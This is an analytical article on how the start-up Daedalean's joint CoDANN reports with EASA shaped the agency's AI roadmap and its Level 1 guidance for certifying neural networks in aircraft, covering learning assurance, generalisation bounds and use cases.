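# Daedalean's influence on EASA's AI roadmaps and its guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning

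## The approval problem and EASA's first AI roadmap, 2018 to March 2020

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the European Union. Daedalean, a start-up founded in Zurich in 2016, develops camera-based flight software that relies on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from example data instead of written instructions. Between 2019 and 2021 the two worked together on how a regulator could approve such a network for use in an aircraft. They published their answers in two reports titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), with CoDANN I appearing in March 2020 and CoDANN II in May 2021. In the same period EASA began to publish its own plans and guidance for artificial intelligence (AI), starting with a roadmap in February 2020. Some of the later guidance cites the joint work. Daedalean's influence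 on the first roadmap is less certain, because the roadmap came out about a month before CoDANN I.

### How regulators approve aircraft software

Testing alone cannot show that airliner software is safe enough. For failures that could bring down a large aeroplane, the accepted target is about one per billion flight hours, and no manufacturer can fly that long before the first sale. Software also does not wear out, so when it fails, somebody has usually made a mistake in specifying, designing or writing it. Regulators therefore look at how a company built the software, and ask for evidence that it found and removed such mistakes. This is called development assurance. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (December 2021) defines it as all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have identified and corrected errors in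 requirements, design and implementation.

Engineers start with the whole aircraft and assess what would happen if each function failed. The more severe the effect, the more rigorous the development must be. The main software standard, DO-178C, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. ARP4754A and ARP4761 cover systems and their safety assessment, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware.

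Engineers usually draw the process as a letter V. They work down the left side by breaking the aircraft's requirements into smaller ones for the system, then the software, then a detailed design, and a programmer writes the code at the bottom. They work up the right side by verifying small units of code, then the assembled software, then the complete system, each against the requirements at the same level on the left. For example, if an aircraft must warn its crew below a certain height, engineers break that requirement into smaller ones for reading the altimeter, comparing two numbers and sounding a tone. Each of these ends in a few lines of code with their own tests.

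Tracing links the stages of the V. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that DO-178 requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. This exposes code that may do something nobody asked for and requirements that nobody has implemented. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their requirement-based tests have run. If no test has run a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

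### Why a trained network does not fit

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing nodes with numerical weights on the connections between them. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs on which people have marked the corners of a runway. Engineers can still write the requirement at the top of the V (find the runway in daylight from a given distance) and write and check the short program at the bottom that multiplies inputs by the weights and adds the results. But they cannot fill in the steps between, because nobody chose the individual weights and so none of them can be traced to a requirement.

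Cofer (2023), in slides for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, argued that both of these checks lose their value for neural networks. Traceability becomes irrelevant because neither the layers and weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that can be traced to a requirement. Structural coverage becomes too easy to achieve. A network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a few tests can run all of its code without revealing missing requirements, thin training data or odd behaviour on new images.

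EASA (2020), in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0*, pointed out that a network with fixed weights is deterministic in the mathematical sense, since the same input gives the same output, so randomness is not the problem, as people often think. The difficulty is with new inputs, because the output depends on how the input relates to the training data, and a change too small for a human to notice can alter the result. A network that kept learning in flight would be harder still, and EASA judged this incompatible with the certification processes of the time. It expected to keep using existing development assurance methods at the top of the process, for stating what the system should do, and at the bottom, for the hardware and core software that run the network, but the layer in the middle needed a new method.

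### Daedalean and the Innovation Partnership Contract

EASA was not well placed to solve the approval problem by itself. Its staff, unlike engineers in industry, did not develop AI or work with it directly, and EASA warned in the roadmap that this knowledge gap could harm its core safety functions. Training courses alone would not be enough, so staff also needed practical exposure. EASA listed "the knowledge asymmetry with industry" among its challenges, along with the arrival of new companies that did not necessarily have aviation's safety culture. It called partnership with industry "the only possible way" to meet these challenges.

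The Innovation Partnership Contract (IPC) is one of the instruments EASA created for this purpose. It lets the agency work with a company while a product is still at the concept stage, before any application for certification. The company gets EASA's technical expertise and learns how a regulator thinks, while EASA sees the technology early enough to notice gaps in its rules. EASA uses a memorandum of cooperation for broader exchanges with established manufacturers, including joint training and staff swaps.

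An IPC does not promise the company approval. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a reissue of the 2021 report with an added appendix, includes terms from the second contract between EASA and Daedalean. They state that nothing in the document binds the agency or creates expectations about future certification, and they leave the copyright with Daedalean.

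Daedalean was the kind of newcomer EASA had in mind. The company wanted to build an autopilot that could replace the human pilot, and it worked with aerospace manufacturers and makers of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. By December 2019 it had more than 30 software engineers, as well as avionics specialists and pilots, according to a press release that Airscope reprinted as *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). It brought a camera-based landing guidance system, one of its main developments, to the first joint project. It had a commercial interest in the outcome because it could not sell the product for its intended uses without an accepted method of approval.

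### What EASA put into Roadmap 1.0

In October 2018 EASA set up an internal task force to find out how AI would change aviation and the agency itself, and what EASA should do about it. This led to the roadmap of February 2020, which Dubois described in *EASA Releases Roadmap On Artificial Intelligence Use* as the beginning of an answer to manufacturers asking how to certify an AI-based system. EASA called the roadmap an initial proposal and planned to amend it every year. The agency reported that it had already received the first project applications with limited use of machine learning.

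EASA considered aircraft, maintenance, air traffic management, drones, cybersecurity and its own handling of safety data, and chose one common policy for all of them instead of separate guidance for each. It thought the existing rules for aircraft design were open enough to allow machine learning. It thought even CS 25.1309, the central rule on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, could remain in place if somebody developed new means of compliance, which are accepted ways for an applicant to show that a system meets the rule.

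EASA divided the missing work into four "building blocks":

- **Trustworthiness analysis** asks whether an application respects the seven requirements that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in April 2019, among them human oversight, transparency and technical robustness. Every applicant would have to pass through it before EASA evaluated the rest.
- **Learning assurance** is the counterpart of development assurance for the part of a system that learns. EASA wanted to shift attention to the completeness and correctness of the data, to bias, to measured accuracy and to new methods of verification.
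- **Explainability** concerns whether a human can understand how the system reached its output. EASA's example was a network that told wolves from dogs with fairly good accuracy, and did so by looking for snow in the background.
- **Safety risk mitigation** starts from the expectation that nobody will be able to open the "black box" completely. A conventional backup system might then take over when a monitor detects a bad output, or a human might stay in command.

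The learning assurance block had the longest list of topics: specifying the intended function, managing data, choosing training and test data, selecting and tuning the model, and verifying both the training and the finished network running on its target computer. The guidance on these topics did not exist yet, and EASA wrote that all four blocks would "require further investigation and research".

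It also proposed a scale of three levels, according to how much the human still does, and tied its timetable to them.

| Level | Division of work | First guidance planned | Final guidance planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine assists a human | 2021 | 2026 |
| 2 | Human and machine collaborate: one performs a function, the other monitors | 2022 | 2026 |
| 3 | The machine performs functions without human intervention in operation | 2024 | 2028 |

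EASA based the dates on what industry had told it. Manufacturers expected the first approvals in 2025, for systems that assist pilots, followed by single-pilot airliners in 2030 and autonomous airliners from 2035.

### Did the joint work shape the roadmap?

The order of publication is only weak evidence against the first joint project's influence on the roadmap, because most of the work, and possibly all of the research, was over before the roadmap appeared. This holds for both published accounts of the project's dates. Cima and colleagues date it from July 2019 to March 2020 and call it a ten-month project, although those dates span nine months at most. Alcock (2020), reporting on the start of the second project, wrote that experts from both sides had completed a ten-month study in January 2020, which would put its start in the spring of 2019. Perhaps the research ended in January and preparing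 the public version took until March, but that is a guess.

The project and the roadmap also involved the same people. Guillaume Soudain led the project for EASA. In the press release that Airscope reprinted, Daedalean's chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, thanked the group under Soudain and spoke of drawing on the expertise inside the agency's AI task force, which was set up to develop the roadmap. The release dates the task force to 2019, but EASA's own date of October 2018 is better. EASA's staff could therefore have carried ideas from the meetings with Daedalean into the roadmap within days. They could just as easily have carried ideas the other way, since the task force had been at work for most of a year before the project began.

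The roadmap does not name Daedalean or any other IPC partner. Its timeline puts EASA's first AI contracts and applications in 2019, and it mentions that EASA had launched IPCs with major industry partners and with "start-ups developing AI-based solutions". That description fits Daedalean, but the plural suggests that it was not the only one. The joint report is not among the roadmap's eight references, but it was not yet public, so little can be inferred from its absence. The references do include other plausible sources: the Commission's ethics guidelines, a 2019 technical report on AI in future aircraft systems, a 2015 NASA study on certifying adaptive systems, and the explainable AI programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. The trustworthiness block clearly comes from the ethics guidelines.

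The glossary contains a more interesting trace of Daedalean. EASA gave sources for many of its definitions, often popular websites, but none for "neural network", "training" or "robustness". The entry on neural networks ends with a statement that the document refers to a type "particularly suited to process image data", the convolutional network. This is odd in a roadmap that also covers speech recognition, predictive maintenance and decision trees, though it would be natural in a report about a landing camera. EASA repeated the entry in its 2021 Level 1 guidance, directly above a shorter definition of convolutional networks that contains the same phrase about image data. EASA credited the shorter definition to "Daedalean, 2020", meaning CoDANN I.

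The match makes some shared drafting likely. It does not show who wrote the phrase first, because EASA's staff were working on both texts in the same months, and a glossary phrase is minor in any case. The other two terms provide no further evidence. EASA kept its definition of training almost unchanged in the Level 1 guidance, without crediting Daedalean. It changed the definition of robustness from producing the same outputs when an input varies within a region to producing the expected outputs, and added a second definition from a French research group's white paper.

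The roadmap omits two ideas that were central to CoDANN I, which is better evidence against a strong influence. One is the W-shaped process, a version of the V adapted to machine learning. The other is that a guarantee of generalisation, meaning good performance on data the network has not seen, is crucial. EASA (2020) included both under learning assurance when it presented its progress at a symposium that November. The roadmap does list topics for learning assurance in roughly the same order as the steps of the W, but anyone building such a system would work in that order, from data to training, evaluation and deployment. If Daedalean's work had set the roadmap's direction, at least one of its two most distinctive ideas would probably appear there, unless EASA was holding them back for the report.

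EASA also presents the report as following from the roadmap. When it announced CoDANN I, it called the report "a first major step" in defining learning assurance, a building block that the roadmap had introduced, and said the project had investigated the challenges identified in the roadmap. This cannot be quite right if taken literally, since the project began more than six months before the roadmap came out. Either the task force already had a draft list of challenges, or the partners fitted their findings to the list at the end. Cima and colleagues likewise count the project among the first to carry out the roadmap. Outsiders have adopted the same order. For example, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes CoDANN I as a study of a concept that EASA had introduced. Daedalean says on its website that the two reports "partly led to"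 a different document, the Level 1 guidance.

Daedalean therefore appears to have played a modest role in Roadmap 1.0. It was probably one of several partners EASA's task force learned from while writing the roadmap, and a sentence or two of the glossary may come from the joint drafting. No document shows that Daedalean supplied the four blocks, the three levels or the timetable. EASA had named learning assurance and outlined what it should cover, and the joint project was the first serious attempt to work out the details.

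## What the two joint reports worked out, 2019 to 2021

CoDANN I set out the steps for developing a neural network for an aircraft and a way to estimate how well the network would perform on images it had never processed. EASA and Daedalean tried both on Daedalean's landing guidance camera. CoDANN II covered the computer that runs the network in flight, using a system that detects other aircraft as the example. In both projects, they assumed that the network would be trained on labelled examples and that its weights would stay fixed in operation.

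### The W-shaped process

The V of ordinary development has a single lowest point, but machine learning needs two, because engineers first train a model on powerful computers on the ground and then convert it to run on different hardware in the aircraft. This turns the V into a W. Cima and colleagues describe its steps, which look like this for a landing camera:

1. Requirements management. Engineers follow ARP4754A, as for any other system, to decide what the network must do and how often it may fail.
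2. Data management. They collect images that match the requirements, label them and divide them into three sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Learning process management. Before training starts, they choose the measures of error, the network designs to try, the rule for selecting among them, and the training hardware and software.
4. Model training. They train candidate networks on the first set, compare them on the validation set, and repeat this until they have the best one.
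5. Learning process verification. They run the chosen model on the test set, estimate its performance on new data and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
6. Model implementation. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Inference model verification and integration. "Inference" means running a trained network on new inputs. Engineers check the speed and memory use of the converted model, as they would for any avionics software, and check that it is still accurate enough.
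8. Independent data and learning verification. They go back over the data to confirm that it was complete and representative, and that they used it correctly throughout.

Engineers then verify the system's requirements in the usual way, at the top right of the W.

In this process, engineers trace the requirements to the data, and the data to a measured performance, instead of tracing each line of code to a requirement. A gap in the data can therefore undermine everything that follows. Cima and colleagues recall the folklore story of a tank detector that had really learned to tell the time of day. An engineer who had checked whether the images with and without tanks were spread evenly over the day would have found the fault before training. This check only works if somebody has listed time of day among the conditions that matter. EASA later asked developers to define such conditions as an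 operational design domain (ODD). But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, still found too little guidance on how to do it.

CoDANN II renamed step 8 of the process, which CoDANN I had called "data verification", and added "integration" to the name of step 7. Both changes came from EASA's draft Level 1 guidance of April 2021, so by then the joint work was also taking wording from the agency's guidance.

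The other revision corrected a phrase in CoDANN I that Cima and colleagues call "somewhat misleading". They explain that the repeated cycle of training and comparison belongs entirely to step 4 and does not involve the test set. A developer who tries many models on the test images and keeps the best one will tend to pick a model that happened to suit those images, so its score will be too high. Cima and colleagues still allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control.

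### The generalisation gap

A network can score well on its training images and badly on new ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error developers measured and the error they should expect in operation. They cannot observe the operational error in advance, so they look for an upper limit on the gap. Cima and colleagues regard such limits as the basis for any use of machine learning in safety-critical systems.

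One classical limit depends on the complexity of the type of model, measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of examples that models of that type can sort into two classes in every possible way. A model type with a high VC dimension is flexible enough to memorise its training data, so good results on that data prove less. In the form that appears in CoDANN II, the limit is

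gap ≤ √( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

where d is the VC dimension, N the number of training examples, δ the tolerated chance that the bound fails, and log the natural logarithm. The examples must be independent draws from the conditions in which the system will operate.

As an illustration, let d be one million and N be 100 million. Then log(2N/d) is log(200), or about 5.3, and the term with δ is too small to matter. The fraction is about 0.053, and its square root is about 0.23. If the network misjudges 1% of its training images, the bound guarantees only that it will misjudge no more than about 24% of new ones. Reducing the square root to 0.01 would take about 120 billion images.

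Real networks are likely to fare worse. Cima and colleagues cite a result by Peter Bartlett and others that the VC dimension of a common type of network grows at most in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights. Leaving out the constant factor, this product is nearly a million for a network with just 10,000 weights in ten layers, and the detectors that interested Daedalean can have around 100 million weights. The bound is so loose because it covers every model of the given type, including the worst, and doesn't account for how the particular model was trained.

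A bound from a separate test set avoids the problem. The model is already fixed when it meets the test images, so its complexity doesn't affect the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts the gap below √(log(1/δ)/(2N)), where N is now the number of test images and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. If that chance is 1%, about 23,000 images are enough for a bound of 0.01. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 finished models on the test set, the practice that CoDANN II warned about, needs about 58,000 images for the same assurance.

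But an uncertainty of one percentage point is far too large for aviation. To show with 99% confidence that a network fails on fewer than one image in 10,000, developers would need about 46,000 test images without a single failure. For one in ten million, they would need 46 million. The images must also be independent. Successive frames from one runway approach show almost the same scene, so a long video may count for little more than a few images. Cima and colleagues accept bounds from complexity, testing or a combination of the two. Given these numbers, the argument for a large network would have to rest mostly on testing.

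### The landing guidance system

The landing guidance system in CoDANN I had a camera, conventional software to prepare the images, a neural network, and more conventional software to track and filter the results. The network located the corners of the runway in one colour image of 512 by 512 pixels at a time. The filter then combined the positions from successive images into steadier guidance. The partners deliberately limited the network to single images and left everything that depends on time to conventional software, which engineers already know how to analyse.

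The filter matters so much because a network that is rarely wrong about a single image can still make several errors an hour. Suppose the network gives a wrong answer on one image in 10,000, a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, and processes ten images a second, a figure chosen for illustration. In an hour it processes 36,000 images and makes 3.6 errors on average. The usual target for a hazardous failure on a large aeroplane is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If every wrong image led to a hazardous failure, the system would miss that target by a factor of 36 million.

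An error on a single image need not do any harm, since the filter can reject a runway that jumps sideways for a tenth of a second. Suppose the filter fails only after three errors in a row. If the errors are independent, this happens about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which meets the target. If each error instead gives the next image a 50% chance of being wrong too, it happens about 0.9 times an hour, which makes the system unusable even though the network's failure rate on single images has hardly changed.

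The safety case therefore depends on whether errors come singly or in runs, which CoDANN I mentioned only briefly. CoDANN II distinguishes the two cases. Isolated errors, which changing one pixel might correct, should be close to independent from frame to frame. Other errors occur because the training data had too few examples of a certain kind of scene, and the network may then keep failing for as long as the scene lasts. A good average can hide such weaknesses, so developers have to measure the error separately for different parts of the operating conditions. They also have to test whether the errors average out to zero, because most filters assume this and the generalisation bound does not guarantee it.

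When EASA (2021) announced the second report, it wrote that the first project had shown neural networks to be feasible in safety-critical applications. That summary is generous, since EASA had noted when it published CoDANN I a year earlier that the partners worked with certain assumptions and one specific use case. They had shown how an applicant could build a safety argument for a network, and that traditional safety assessment could accommodate it with some adaptations, but they had not taken a product through certification.

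### From the training computer to the aircraft

CoDANN I dealt with performance largely in the abstract, treating a network as a mathematical function. In practice, developers train networks on graphics processors with proprietary drivers, often on rented cloud machines, and with very large software packages. One of these, TensorFlow, had more than 9,500 source files in C++ and 3,000 in Python in April 2021. It is hard to guarantee what this combination of hardware and software computes.

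The computer in the aircraft has to meet aviation standards, and choosing a chip for it is difficult. CoDANN II estimates that a detector handling six 12-megapixel images a second can need about ten trillion operations a second. Ordinary processors that come with certification evidence are too slow. Graphics processors are fast enough, but their makers treat important details of the design as trade secrets. The partners analysed this problem in an appendix that they kept confidential until 2024. Chips with custom logic give developers more control and insight, but the developers have to verify that logic themselves.

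Moving the model between the two computers can change its behaviour. Developers often quantise the weights, converting them from 32-bit decimal numbers to 8-bit integers. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, this rounds each one to the nearest of 256 values about 0.008 apart. Developers may also prune the network by removing weights that contribute little. Even without these changes, two computers can get slightly different results if they add the same numbers in a different order.

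Ideally, engineers would prove that the converted model gives the same output as the original for every possible input. Cima and colleagues also consider weaker conditions, such as outputs that stay within a small margin of each other for every input or only on average, though they concede that even these may be hard to prove. But generalisation bounds usually depend on the type of model, the data and the measured error, not on how developers produced the model. Engineers can therefore run the data through the converted model on the aircraft's own hardware and calculate the bound for that model, without first proving that it matches the original closely enough.

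This is probably the most practical idea in CoDANN II, since it makes the opaque training computer matter much less. Its drawbacks are that flight hardware is not built to process huge datasets, the bound has to suit the converted type of model, and the link back to training becomes less direct. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend that developers quantise and prune during training where they can, and still compare the two models' errors as a check.

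### Explanations and unfamiliar inputs

Explainability was one of the four building blocks in EASA's roadmap, and CoDANN I had said little about explaining individual outputs. Cima and colleagues distinguish explaining a whole system from explaining a single output, and ask who needs each explanation, because a pilot has seconds to understand it and an accident investigator may have months. They argue that learning assurance itself explains the whole system, through its data, its process and its statistics, and that this explanation is stronger than any available for complex human decisions. This stretches the meaning of "explanation", because a bound on how often a network fails does not explain why it failed on a particular image. The partners themselves recommend further methods for that purpose.

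They found two main uses for such methods, which were giving pilots and investigators information about individual outputs and finding mistakes in the data. For example, one of Daedalean's networks mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a roughly cone-shaped part, so the network may have been relying on that shape.

The methods can also mislead. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the network. Cima and colleagues cite experiments in which Julius Adebayo and others compared the maps of trained and untrained networks, and of networks trained on correct and on shuffled labels. Some popular techniques failed these basic checks. If the maps barely differ, they cannot show what the network has learned. Cima and colleagues propose that developers run such tests before relying on a technique.

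All the statistical guarantees assume that the images in flight resemble those in the development data. Detecting images that don't is called out-of-distribution detection. This is difficult because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. The partners' solution is to check a shorter description of the image. It can include flight conditions such as altitude and time of day, measures such as brightness and contrast, or a summary produced by a second neural network. If the description falls outside the expected range, so does the image. An image can pass the check yet be unfamiliar in a way that the description leaves out.

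Other engineers had proposed relying mostly on a monitor and a backup system, which EASA's roadmap had also mentioned. A 2017 ASTM standard takes this approach, but EASA did not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance. Cima and colleagues accept the approach where it is feasible, as it may be for a taxiing aircraft that can brake, but not as a general substitute for assuring the network. A monitor able to recognise missed traffic might have to be as complex as the traffic detector, and even a perfect monitor reveals failures without making them rarer. They conclude that the network, its filter and its input monitor together need a high assurance level.

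### The traffic detection system

The second use case was another Daedalean product, which detects other aircraft. A forward-facing camera takes 12-megapixel images, and conventional software cuts them into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A network draws a box around each aircraft it finds, with a category and a confidence value. A tracker then links the boxes from successive images, confirms a track before reporting it, and fills in short gaps. The system is meant to supplement existing collision avoidance equipment, which relies on other aircraft carrying compatible devices. It works in daylight and good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground. The task is demanding because aircraft can appear very small in the images. In one of the report's examples, a helicopter takes up a single pixel.

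About 70% of detections with a stated confidence of 70% should be correct. With modern networks, the actual share is often different, and a filter that uses the confidence values without correcting them will carry the error into its own results.

The partners assessed the system in two roles, as an adviser to a pilot and as an input to a fully autonomous aircraft.

| Failure | Advising a pilot | Full autonomy |
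|---|---|---|
| System stops working and reports it | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if other traffic poses a threat |
| System stops working without warning, no threat nearby | Major | Hazardous |
| System stops working without warning, threat nearby | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| System gives misleading information without warning | Major, or hazardous if other traffic poses a threat | Catastrophic |

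The same camera and network must thus meet much stricter requirements once no pilot is looking out of the window. The advisory role has milder ratings on the assumption that the crew will stay as alert to other traffic as they would be without the system. That assumption is questionable, because people may come to depend on a reliable aid.

The full report had 136 pages and the public extract 113, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). For confidentiality, the partners removed the fault trees, the assurance levels they assigned to each component and the analysis of the tracker, so the public can see how severe each failure would be but not whether the system meets the resulting targets. They also left some questions for later, including how to approve a network retrained after certification and how far to relax the requirements for less critical uses.

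## What the Level 1 guidance of 2021 took from the reports

EASA opened a draft of its Level 1 guidance for public comment in April 2021, a month before its second project with Daedalean ended. It published the final version, Issue 01, in December 2021. Issue 01 cites CoDANN I several times, often by section number, so readers can trace particular ideas from the joint work into the guidance.

### How the guidance works

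EASA calls the document a concept paper. EASA said on release that the paper was meant to show applicants early what the agency might expect of them and to provide a base for later guidance on Levels 2 and 3. Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback* (2021) described the April draft as a preview of the standards engineers could expect to face.

The concept paper is not binding. EASA disclaims liability for its accuracy and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. However, EASA may use its contents in a particular project through a certification review item, a document the agency uses to settle questions that existing rules do not answer. The paper covers only models that learn from labelled examples and whose weights stay fixed after approval, as the two joint projects did.

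EASA also splits Level 1 in two. Level 1A systems gather or analyse information for a person, while Level 1B systems help the person choose between options, for instance by suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot checks before tuning the radio.

The four building blocks of Roadmap 1.0 became 72 numbered objectives.

| Building block | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | 14 | CO-04: define how people will operate the system and the conditions it is meant for (its ODD) |
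| Learning assurance | 39 | DM-09: divide the data into three independent sets for training, validation and testing |
| Explainability | 17 | EXP-11: let the user get an explanation, or more detail, on request |
| Safety risk mitigation | 2 | SRM-01: decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection |

More than half of the objectives belong to learning assurance, the block the joint work had concentrated on. For many of them, EASA adds an "anticipated" means of compliance, a first suggestion of how an applicant might meet the objective. For the extra layer of protection, EASA suggests the monitor and backup system mentioned in the roadmap, or a switch that lets the crew turn the function off. Applicants may use such devices to make up for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. EASA leaves some objectives to the applicant's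 discretion for less critical systems.

### The W-shaped process

The largest borrowing is the W-shaped process, which EASA uses without a citation. EASA introduces it with the words "EASA proposes" and builds the learning assurance chapter around it. Nine of the chapter's twelve sections follow the W from the requirements at the top left to their verification at the top right. The other three cover planning, configuration management and quality assurance, which EASA carried over from ordinary development.

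The process came from the first joint project. Cima and colleagues call it an important outcome and a foundation for future guidance, and report that others had already tried it successfully on different aviation applications. EASA's staff took part in the project, so they could reasonably present the process as their own.

By adopting the W, EASA also fixed the order in which an applicant has to produce evidence. EASA warns that developers who respond to poor results on the test images by collecting more data and retraining the network may spoil the test set, because they have used it to improve the network, and may need to create a new one. CoDANN II had corrected CoDANN I on a closely related point, the use of test images to choose between models.

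### Checking the data

In Objective DM-10, EASA asks applicants to validate and verify their data throughout the process. This includes checking that the data are complete, meaning that they cover all the conditions in which the system will operate. EASA suggests dividing those conditions into boxes, such as rain at a certain altitude in the early morning, and counting the examples in each. It concedes that this may not scale, since ten conditions with ten ranges each would produce ten billion boxes.

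The data must also be representative, meaning that conditions occur in it in the same proportions as in operation. Standard statistical tests can check this for simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, but they miss too much when applied to whole images, because nobody can list every background a camera might capture.

EASA addresses this problem with CoDANN I's "distribution discriminator", a function that returns the probability that data come from the intended conditions. Developers have to show that the function gives a high probability for data from those conditions and a low one for other data. They can do this with unlabelled images, so the check takes relatively little work, and the approach doesn't depend on a particular algorithm or type of data.

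A discriminator can be trusted only as far as developers have tested it on unsuitable examples. One that reliably rejects night images may still accept images taken through a dirty lens if nobody tested it on any. EASA leaves the details of the test to be settled for each use case.

### Guarantees about new data

Objective LM-04 reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees." EASA relies on CoDANN I to explain it. An applicant chooses the largest generalisation gap to tolerate and the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it, then has to show that the model meets both limits. EASA gives the bound based on VC dimension as an example.

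The guidance then repeats the main reservation of CoDANN I, which it cites again, that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It adds that sharper bounds may become available. In the meantime, it points applicants to bounds from the testing phase, citing work by Kenji Kawaguchi and others, and notes that these require a large test set in addition to the training data.

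This creates a problem with a later objective, LM-13, which requires the applicant to verify the anticipated bounds on the test set. This check makes sense for a bound calculated from the training data and the complexity of the model. If the bound came from the test set, checking it against the same images adds no evidence. EASA asks only for a record of the evidence and does not address this case.

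The guarantee is an input to the safety assessment. If it is too weak to meet the safety target, the applicant can constrain the training further or change the system around the network, for example by adding redundancy. EASA allows applicants to estimate failure rates from the expected error in operation, but cautions that this error is an average. Developers must therefore still address errors that cluster in certain scenes, a problem that CoDANN II examined in more detail.

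LM-11 calls for an analysis of stability. EASA cites CoDANN I for the concern that small changes in the training data, such as replaced examples, added noise or wrong labels, could lead to a different network. For example, if developers replaced 1% of the images and retrained a runway detector, it might fail on approaches that the old one handled. The old network's good score would then have depended partly on which images they happened to collect.

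A separate robustness objective, LM-12, covers disturbances that occur in flight, such as sensor noise. For this objective, EASA draws on the testing approach of DO-178C and does not cite the joint work.

### The landing camera as an example

EASA opens its annex of use cases with the landing guidance system from CoDANN I. It chose a limited version that shows the pilot an image of the runway on a cockpit display and does not guide the aircraft. Because this version only adds information and suggests no action, EASA classed it as Level 1A. Connecting it to an autopilot would probably raise it to Level 2 and bring more severe failure conditions.

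The example shows what some of the objectives would mean in practice:

- Several people label the runway corners independently, so that one person's mistakes do not go unnoticed.
- Separate groups prepare the test images and the images used in development, and the designers have no access to the test images.
- The developers repeat the training with slightly different data and check that the resulting models perform about equally well.
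- To estimate performance on new images, they combine a bound from the model's complexity with one from a large test set.

EASA concludes that an applicant could fully meet all the objectives for trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance and explainability, and so would need no extra layer of protection. The example does not justify this much confidence, because EASA works through only 20 of the 72 objectives, none of which covers explainability or moving the model to the aircraft's computer. EASA said it did not intend each use case to be complete, but an incomplete example can't show that the remaining objectives would cause no difficulty, particularly when EASA had just conceded that the available bounds are often too loose.

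The case is still good evidence of Daedalean's influence. EASA used the company's product to test whether its own objectives were practical, and refers readers to CoDANN I for the concept of operations, the preliminary hazard assessment and the choice of error measures.

### Traces of CoDANN II

EASA cites CoDANN II once. In objective EXP-03, EASA asks applicants to identify methods for explaining the model as a whole or its individual outputs, and it refers them to the report for techniques suited to image networks, including saliency maps and pictures of what a network's filters respond to. EASA calls the material illustrative because it applies mainly to computer vision. EASA does not repeat CoDANN II's warning that some popular saliency maps fail basic checks, but in objective EXP-12 it asks applicants to ensure that explanations of outputs are valid.

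The reference list contains CoDANN I but not CoDANN II. This looks like an oversight, since CoDANN II is cited in the text by author and year, like the other sources.

Two other passages resemble CoDANN II without mentioning it. EASA wants developers to deal with pruning and quantisation as part of training if these could change the model's behaviour, much as CoDANN II recommends. EASA also asks applicants to assess the differences between the training computer and the one used for verification, unless they verify all the model's properties on the aircraft's own hardware. That exception matches the report's suggestion to calculate the generalisation bound directly for the converted model.

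These similarities are weaker evidence of influence than a citation would be. Engineers could have reached either conclusion independently. EASA's staff were also working on both texts in the same months, so either text could have influenced the other.

EASA did not include the traffic detection system among the use cases in Issue 01, although Cima and colleagues had expected EASA to add it to the updated guidance as an example. Issue 01 mentions a visual traffic detection display only in passing, as an instance of Level 1A.

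### What came from elsewhere

Daedalean had no visible influence on the ethics objectives. For ET-01, EASA adapted the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, a checklist that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2020. Its questions include whether people might rely too much on the system and whether the system could harm the environment. EASA considers many of these questions answered once an applicant has met the technical objectives, and leaves some, such as those on discrimination and jobs, to other authorities.

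EASA also drew repeatedly on a 2021 white paper on machine learning in certified systems by DEEL, a research group based in Toulouse. It cited the paper for good practice on data quality, data sampling methods, the explanations that different kinds of user need, and definitions of resilience and robustness. It also relied on DEEL for the caution that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further research. This caution qualifies one of the main ideas EASA took from CoDANN I, the use of generalisation guarantees in a safety assessment.

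Cima and colleagues describe DEEL's findings as compatible with their own and list its white paper among the publications that cite CoDANN I. Some of the joint report's ideas may therefore also have reached EASA through DEEL.

Other parts of the guidance came from other sources. EASA distinguished its levels of AI using a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman and others, which divides automation into acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions and carrying them out. EASA took its definition of the operational design domain from a standard for automated cars.

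EASA names only one other contributor of use cases: EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic. Its two examples fill nearly forty pages, compared with seven for the landing camera. One predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend, using almost three years of flight records. The other calculates how closely aircraft can safely follow each other on final approach.

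EUROCONTROL's examples cover parts of the guidance that the landing camera example does not. In the climb-rate project, engineers fitted the finished model into existing air traffic software and replayed past days of traffic, finding average improvements of about 5%. They had not yet investigated the model's robustness.

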